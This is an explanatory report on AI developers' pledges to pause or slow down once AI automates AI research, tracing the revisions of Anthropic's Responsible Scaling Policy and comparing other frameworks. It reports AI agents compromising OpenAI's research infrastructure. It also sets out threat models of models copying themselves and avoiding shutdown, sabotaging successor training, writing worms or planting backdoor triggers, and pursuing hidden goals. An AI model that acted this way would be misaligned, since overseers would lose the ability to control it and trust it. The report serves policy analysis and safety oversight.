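# AI developers' pledges to slow or stop when AI begins to automate AI research

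## What these pledges are and why AI research is the trigger

Several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, have publicly promised to stop, slow down or add protections once their own models take over much of the work of AI research. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Most of the promises are part of a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

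METR found that the dangers these frameworks mention most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. The last is less obviously dangerous, because finding a faster way to train a model doesn't directly harm anyone, whereas a recipe for a pathogen can kill people. What AI models already do inside the companies that build them helps explain why companies include it.

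### What AI models do in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows a scheme from the research group Epoch AI in dividing AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

AI has gone furthest in the building phase. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview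 reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Proposing ideas is harder, but AI models have begun to do it. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents, models that act on their own over many steps, the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

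AI agents did much worse on a test that was closer to invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. This figure is only a rough guide, because the test was an early version and used a single technique for comparison.

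OpenAI also reports using agents heavily while still depending on people. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI calls the result a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

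Epoch AI's automation scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through levels at which AI assists, collaborates and leads, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Anthropic applied the scale to its own research and development. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. A Claude model also did the grading, which is a reason for some caution about the percentages.

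Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI, which improves the one after it, lies beyond the top of the scale. The process is "full" when it needs no human intervention or understanding. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, retells Good's argument and regards the modern version as speculative too. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go. One reason for doubt is that the tasks AI cannot do become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up. OpenAI expects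 this in its own research, and expects limited computing power to slow progress too.

No single event separates a useful coding assistant from a system that builds its own successor, so a company making a pledge about AI research has to choose how much automation will trigger the pledge.

### Why developers single out this capability

The main worry is speed. Faster research could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, judging the risks and testing safeguards, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. One version of the highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's framework is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which OpenAI illustrates as four weeks. Suppose a company needs a month to test a new model for dangerous behaviour. At the 2024 pace, it would finish several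 months before the next generation arrived, but at the faster pace the next generation would be ready before the tests ended.

AI could also speed up safety research. This is part of OpenAI's case for building an automated researcher, since the same system could work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and on defences against dangerous AI. How much this would help depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as other AI research, which OpenAI concedes it cannot assume. Anthropic's most striking results came from exercises in which people had chosen the measure of success beforehand, and it may be harder to define one for questions such as whether a model has hidden aims.

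A second worry is that the more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes its successor. A model with wide access to a company's systems could tamper with how the company trains or deploys later models. Anthropic added this danger to its policy in 2026 as "high-stakes sabotage", according to Williams and Freund's analysis of the policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Progress in AI research also improves models' other abilities. Amazon makes this link explicit in its threshold, which covers models that could replace human researchers and so speed up the development of AI that helps with weapons or hacking.

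All of this can happen during internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before the company sells anything. AI research differs from weapons in this respect. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal the frameworks grew out of, describes a model that could guide someone through making a bioweapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it could not control what users did, it would have to keep the model out of use. A company can remove much of this risk by limiting access, because the harm depends on someone getting hold of the model.

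Limiting release does far less to reduce the risk from a model that speeds up AI research, because the users who matter are the company's own staff and other copies of the model. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference in general terms. It requires safeguards against severe harm before deployment for models at the level it calls High, and during development for those at the level it calls Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Keeping a product off the market would not have prevented the internal problem OpenAI had in July 2026, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

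Withholding a model from customers reduces the danger from weapons-related capabilities more than the danger from automated AI research. A company can often delay weapons risks this way, although it must still protect the model from theft, and METR's proposal would restrict even internal use if the developer could not prevent misuse by its own users. If a company withholds a model that can automate AI research but uses it fully in its own laboratory, most of the danger remains.

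### From threshold to response

METR, then named ARC Evals, published its proposal in September 2023. Under the proposal, if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, its developer must either have certain protections in place or stop. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought those fears premature, because developers would stop if danger appeared but not before. METR acknowledged that this works only if the tests for dangerous abilities are accurate. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and presented them as a first step that companies could take before regulation.

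METR asked for five components in a good policy. The developer should name the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would give early warning, and what it would do if protections fell short. It should also have outsiders check that it keeps its commitments. METR thought developers might need major scientific advances to contain AI that could automate AI research and so quickly create a risk of extinction. In that case, a policy might commit a company to an "indefinite pause".

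A framework works in four steps. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for a stated response. It tests its models against that threshold. It then makes a determination, a formal finding that a model has or has not reached the threshold. The determination puts the required response into effect. OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in August 2026 is an example. The framework had a Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might meet it, OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure research environments without waiting for certainty.

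Each part of a pledge is harder to make firm when the trigger is AI research. Some thresholds describe a worker the model could replace, and others describe the pace of progress. OpenAI uses both at its Critical level, with a superhuman research agent as a leading indicator and a fivefold acceleration in progress, sustained for several months, as a lagging one. The lagging indicator is closer to what people fear, but by the time a company has observed it for several months, the models it was worried about already exist.

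A good test catches danger early without raising constant false alarms, and METR warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that as AI's research abilities improve, they are also becoming harder to measure. METR had already found Claude Mythos Preview near the upper limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure, at 16 hours or more of human work.

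The company has a conflict of interest in deciding whether its model has crossed the line, because a finding that it has may mean a costly delay. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made this point about its own earlier policy when rewriting it in 2026.

### Four kinds of promise

The pledged responses vary widely, and people disagree about which is right. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared, but a halt can mean several things.

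The simplest pledge to state is an unconditional halt. A company would stop building stronger models once one of them could build its own successor, regardless of the company's safeguards or what its rivals were doing. Meta's pledge is conditional. It says it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical risk threshold, but only if it cannot mitigate the risk, and it sets no separate threshold for automated AI research.

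A company that pledges to halt until safeguards are ready can resume once they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes one such pledge, made in 2023, to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Such a pause could last for years if the safeguards need new science.

When tests show that one of Amazon's models has crossed a threshold, including the one for automated AI research, the company promises that its development team will continue work and apply "appropriate safeguards". METR does not list Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development.

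A company can also make its slowdown depend on whether its rivals slow down too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. These statements did not commit any of the companies to slowing down alone. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would hold back only with some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

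### Four questions to ask of each pledge

Companies combine these promises and revise them often, so a pledge's label is a poor guide to its strength. Four questions help show how pledges differ.

- What triggers it? A threshold at which AI replaces a junior researcher comes much earlier than one at which AI does all the research. Vague wording also leaves a company room to argue that it has not arrived.
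- What must the company do? It might have to stop training, stop releasing models, restrict their internal use, or only write a report. The scope matters too. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, much of the computing power went to other models.
- Who decides? Usually the company judges its own models, and outsiders can read the evidence differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
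- What lets it out? METR's 2023 proposal allowed for a developer to continue if it believed that rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. A company can also rewrite the policy, and unless the policy restricts such changes, this may be the easiest exit of all.

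## Anthropic's first promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of the kind METR had proposed. Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) wrote with METR's advice, took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. The May 2025 version, 2.2, stayed in force until February 2026. AI research was not among the original triggers, and by the time Anthropic added it, the company had also given itself more ways to avoid a pause.

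### AI Safety Levels and the pause

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A chess program was ASL-1 because it posed no risk of catastrophe. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was ASL-2. It showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet reliable enough to be much use to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

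Each level required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the containment measures, mostly security against theft of the model's weights, before it trained a model at that level. It needed the deployment measures, such as monitoring for misuse, before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's staff. If the company fell behind on containment, it would have to stop training.

Anthropic committed in the policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Its wording was a little softer in the announcement, where it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped the company's ability to comply. It repeated that sentence in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Williams and Freund note a continuing debate over how strong the commitment ever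 was. The text of the policy supports the stronger reading. The policy also defined scaling as any broad increase in capabilities, whether from more computing power or from better algorithms, so Anthropic could not have honoured a pause by switching to better training methods.

Anthropic argued that such a pause would reward safety work, since solving the safety problem would let the company resume training. It hoped that rivals would adopt similar rules and compete on safety. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

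### The 2023 trigger was autonomy

The autonomy part of ASL-3 concerned a model that might copy itself, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm that would spread to poorly protected computers. In another, it had to retrain an open language model so that a particular question would set off hidden behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

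Automated AI research appeared only in Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4, which described a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". At that point Anthropic was worried about a thief using the model for AI research, rather than about its own use of it.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure counts improvements in training methods as if they were additional computing power. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering the tests would then still be below the danger level at the next round, after a fourfold increase.

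If a model reached the threshold and the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate, with several possible outcomes:

- If the tests had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new ones, amend the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
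- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and executives including the CEO would consider deleting them.

Training would stop first, and the argument about whether it needed to stop would come afterwards. Later versions did not keep this order.

### AI research becomes a trigger

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on October 15. Besides worrying about speed, Anthropic thought the ability to automate AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

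The same revision demoted the autonomy trigger to a "checkpoint". A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed that models at that level needed ASL-3. The revision also redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds determining which set applied.

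A model would reach the new AI research threshold if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", judged by its performance on representative tasks, or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Anthropic gave a number only for the acceleration. The threshold would apply if the company observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow, within one year, by as much as it had grown in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth by multiplying three factors:

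- 4.2 times a year from more computing power
- 2.8 times from more efficient algorithms
- 3 times from improvements made after the main training run.

The product is growth of about 35 times a year. Two years of growth in one year would be 35 squared, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

The threshold is less precise than it looks. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and using 2 instead would more than halve the threshold, to about 550 times. The pace still matters, because version 2.0 called for a full round of testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic hoped to finish each round in about a month. At 35 times a year, effective compute quadruples roughly every 20 weeks, and at 1,000 times a year, roughly every ten. Counting projected growth as well as observed growth was sensible, because it meant that Anthropic would not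 have to wait for a year of acceleration before acting.

Anthropic set no such number for the entry-level researcher. It did not say how reliable the model had to be, or whether a person could still check its work.

Version 2.0 required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard for either ability. That standard should protect a model's weights from most attackers, but not from a state that specifically targets the company. Anthropic expected to need protection against states too, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. It also expected to need a "strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It put off deciding the details until a model reached the checkpoint.

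### One threshold becomes two

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective March 31, turned the two abilities into separate thresholds:

- **AI R&D-4** applied once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Version 2.1 left out the phrase about representative tasks. This threshold required the ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case. In that document Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, drawing on evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.
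- **AI R&D-5** applied to a model that could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", with the same figure of about 1,000 times in a year. It required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights from states. Anthropic expected that it might need still stronger security, and that it would again need an affirmative case.

The numbering is confusing, because AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 for ASL-4.

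The split strengthened the policy by making the affirmative case a requirement at AI R&D-4 rather than an expectation. But it weakened the security requirement for a model that could replace junior researchers, which now needed only ASL-3 security, where version 2.0 had anticipated more. Neither threshold required any of the deployment standards, which covered use by Anthropic's own employees. The affirmative case was therefore the main protection against what a model might do inside the company, where most of the danger from automated AI research lies.

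### How a pause would have come about

By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective May 14, more steps preceded a pause than in 2023. Anthropic would first check whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If it was, or if six months of improvements had accumulated, Anthropic would do a full assessment. It then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had reached one. This put the burden of proof on the company, which was a strength of the later versions. For AI research, it was enough to show that a model could not pass the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint.

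The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, but they did not need approval from either. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the CEO or the officer determined what it meant.

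If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the same two people could approve interim measures that offered the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it expected to do this rarely.

Under the pause, if a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train another model that was as capable or more capable until it had put that security in place and established that the security was sufficient. Training could then continue even if the deployment safeguards were unfinished.

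### Competitors and amendments

In 2023 the exception for competitors' behaviour was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would consult governments first and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

Version 2.0 widened the exception considerably, and later versions kept the new wording. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's clause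 did not require the company to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger first, as METR's 2023 proposal had. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards could now trigger the exception, which had previously required a rogue state. Williams and Freund argue that the clause made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

Anthropic could also change the policy. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board would approve it after consulting the trust. The company had to publish the new version before it took effect and record the differences in a changelog. No outsider could veto a change. Version 2.0 removed the tests from the policy, so the board no longer had to approve them in advance. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval.

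The first year gave some idea of how these revisions would work. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it disclosed in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most, which seems fair. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval from three months to six, and it dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet calculate one reliably.

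### The criticisms of May 2025

The arguments about amendments intensified when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company launched the model under ASL-3 without being sure it needed those safeguards. Anthropic had never moved up a level before, so critics looked at what it had promised to do before doing so.

One of those promises was to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added, correctly, that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the warning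 tests.

Anthropic had announced the change in the changelog to version 2.1. It wrote that it was dropping the commitment because thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and that it would instead review all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The charge that Anthropic hid the change is therefore too strong, although someone who read only the summary would have missed it.

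The other dispute was about timing. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the launch, and its only substantive change was to lower the ASL-3 Security Standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Now it did not have to stop any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" in a series of posts titled *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. Greenblatt suspected that the company might have been in breach of the old standard, but also described ways in which it could have complied.

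Anthropic explained that few employees were in a position to steal a model, and that the threat at AI R&D-4 was mostly sabotage by AI systems inside the company rather than theft. Greenblatt disagreed, because a less careful developer that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 supports this objection, since the danger it described was a malicious AI programme getting hold of the weights.

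Obsolete also asked what a commitment was worth if the company could reverse it. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, and cited the roles of the board and the trust. The rules for updating the policy prevented changes made on a whim or in secret, but still allowed a change shortly before a launch.

### What Anthropic had promised by late 2025

Version 2.2 still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the opening would have concluded that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe. Many people did understand it that way, according to Williams and Freund, and Anthropic did not correct them.

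A careful reader would have expected less at AI R&D-4. Anthropic had put ASL-3 security in place in May 2025, so if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company would mainly have had to write an affirmative case, which its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer would have judged. If they found the case unconvincing, the policy's general rule was to restrict deployment and further scaling, but the specific instruction to pause training depended on security.

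A pause was more plausible at AI R&D-5, because Anthropic would have needed to protect its model weights from states and had not yet set out how. Even then, it could have lowered the requirement if a rival was moving ahead with weaker safeguards.

It was reasonable, then, to believe that Anthropic had promised to pause if its security fell behind its models, unless a competitor's behaviour gave it reason not to, and to expect public notice before it changed that promise. Anthropic gave that notice in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

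## Anthropic's 2026 policy, which drops the promise to pause alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which drops the promise to stop training whenever the company's safeguards fall behind its models. Anthropic now promises to set public safety goals and report regularly on its models' risks. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing.

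### What Anthropic will do alone

The policy centres on a table with three columns. The first lists dangerous capabilities, the second lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the third lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

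The two sets of measures differ most for automated research, but they nearly match for some other dangers. For example, if a model could help a novice make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, and it expects these to meet its own recommendation to the industry.

That threshold covers AI systems that could do all the work of large teams of leading researchers, or "dramatically accelerate" it. The research must be in a field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. Anthropic decided to test only for AI research for now. It would treat the threshold as met once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

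This is roughly the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic removed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, at which a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, so the threshold it removed was the one it was closest to crossing. Williams and Freund point out that this also removed the duty to write an affirmative case.

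The new category of high-stakes sabotage partly fills the gap. It covers models with wide access to sensitive systems, and Anthropic promises to describe these models' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. Anthropic also expects to be able to argue that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, but it does not guarantee this.

At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for three conclusions:

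- Outsiders, including those with the backing of a leading state, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.
- The model will not significantly help malicious insiders to cause one, even if the insider is the chief executive.
- The models do not have dangerous goals, or are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Protecting a model from states would probably mean security close to SL4, the second-highest level on the research institute RAND's scale. The old policy required this kind of protection at AI R&D-5, but the 2026 policy only recommends it.

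Anthropic's own plan is more modest. The company would finish research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It would also test Claude's alignment systematically, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish reports on all of this.

In the two-post critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that none of these measures addresses the central danger of automated AI research, a rapid gain in capabilities. The objection is fair because nothing in the plan would slow the research or give testers more time, though logs and alignment tests might reveal a model tampering with its successor.

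### The Roadmap, risk reports and outside review

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and will grade its own progress. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one simply because it cannot meet it. According to Mowshowitz, the first Roadmap's target dates ran to July 2027, and Anthropic thought automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027.

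Anthropic has met some of the goals. By April 2026 it had launched its security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed ones. In October, almost three months ahead of schedule, it met its red-teaming goal, which was to find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But the goal concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it did little to prepare the company for automated research.

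Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. These include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Williams and Freund regard this as a real improvement, and note that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and it can use the model in the meantime.

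In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry, and why the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

Anthropic must do more if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but defends going ahead partly because rivals' models would pose similar dangers anyway. It must then compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is stricter than the old policy, under which the company only had to tell them about decisions to go ahead.

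Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI R&D threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish criticism. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may act before they finish.

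In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite and defends it in a personal capacity, explains why the review requirement starts so late. He argues that few organisations are suitable reviewers and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer who had seen its secrets. He concedes that the threshold for review should ideally be somewhat lower.

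### If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model can double the pace of AI progress, and knows its security would not stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. Anthropic's duties under the 2026 policy would be quite different from its duties under the earlier one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
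| Security | At least ASL-4, which protects the weights from states | ASL-3, plus research into stronger security |
| Risk from misaligned models | An affirmative case, which Anthropic expected to require | Alignment tests and a published risk analysis |
| Further training | Restrict it until the safeguards are ready | May continue, unless Appendix A applies |
| Approval | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the trust | The same two people, plus the board and the trust if the case for continuing leans heavily on rivals' behaviour |
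| Effect of competition | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is crossing the threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all the relevant rivals are demonstrably safe and it is not |

The old policy's duty to stop was a little less explicit than the table suggests. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote its detailed instructions for a pause with ASL-3 in mind and had not defined ASL-4. But it had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, and its general commitment ruled out training dangerous models without adequate protection. Karnofsky also read the policy as requiring a unilateral pause or slowdown at AI R&D-5.

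Under version 3.0, Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A, which covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has built a model past the AI R&D threshold, or will do so imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay development and deployment until it does. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
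- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay.

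Mowshowitz points out that the list leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with weaker safety measures. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case.

The policy also now favours continuing when the evidence is uncertain. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was below a threshold. Under Appendix A, it has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals, and companies keep much of that evidence secret. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is hard to know what competitors are doing and gives this as a reason not to promise more. A promise to pause without such evidence could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He sees the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside.

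In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to develop procedures for pausing training and to run exercises. Version 3.0 has no equivalent promise, and Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic might not be ready to pause even if it wanted to.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI R&D threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This finding obliges Anthropic to delay only if it also has evidence about its rivals that puts it in one of the first two situations in Appendix A.

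### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that a company could not achieve alone.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. This did not happen, partly because the evidence was unclear. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models arrive before they end. Meanwhile governments, particularly the US federal government, had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

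Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, as an example of a safeguard it could not achieve. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible". This example overstates what the old policy demanded. Williams and Freund equate the policy's ASL-4 security standard with RAND's lower SL4, although Anthropic had expected that AI R&D-5 might require stronger security.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is part of the wider dispute over whether a developer should ever stop alone. Karnofsky argues more specifically that the old policy made honest assessment harder. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from states by then without a pause, possibly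 of several years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but did not think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

This is a serious problem for any company that judges its own models. Version 3.0 reduces the pressure by making the finding much less burdensome for the company, but the finding then also changes little. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from an article in *TIME*, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

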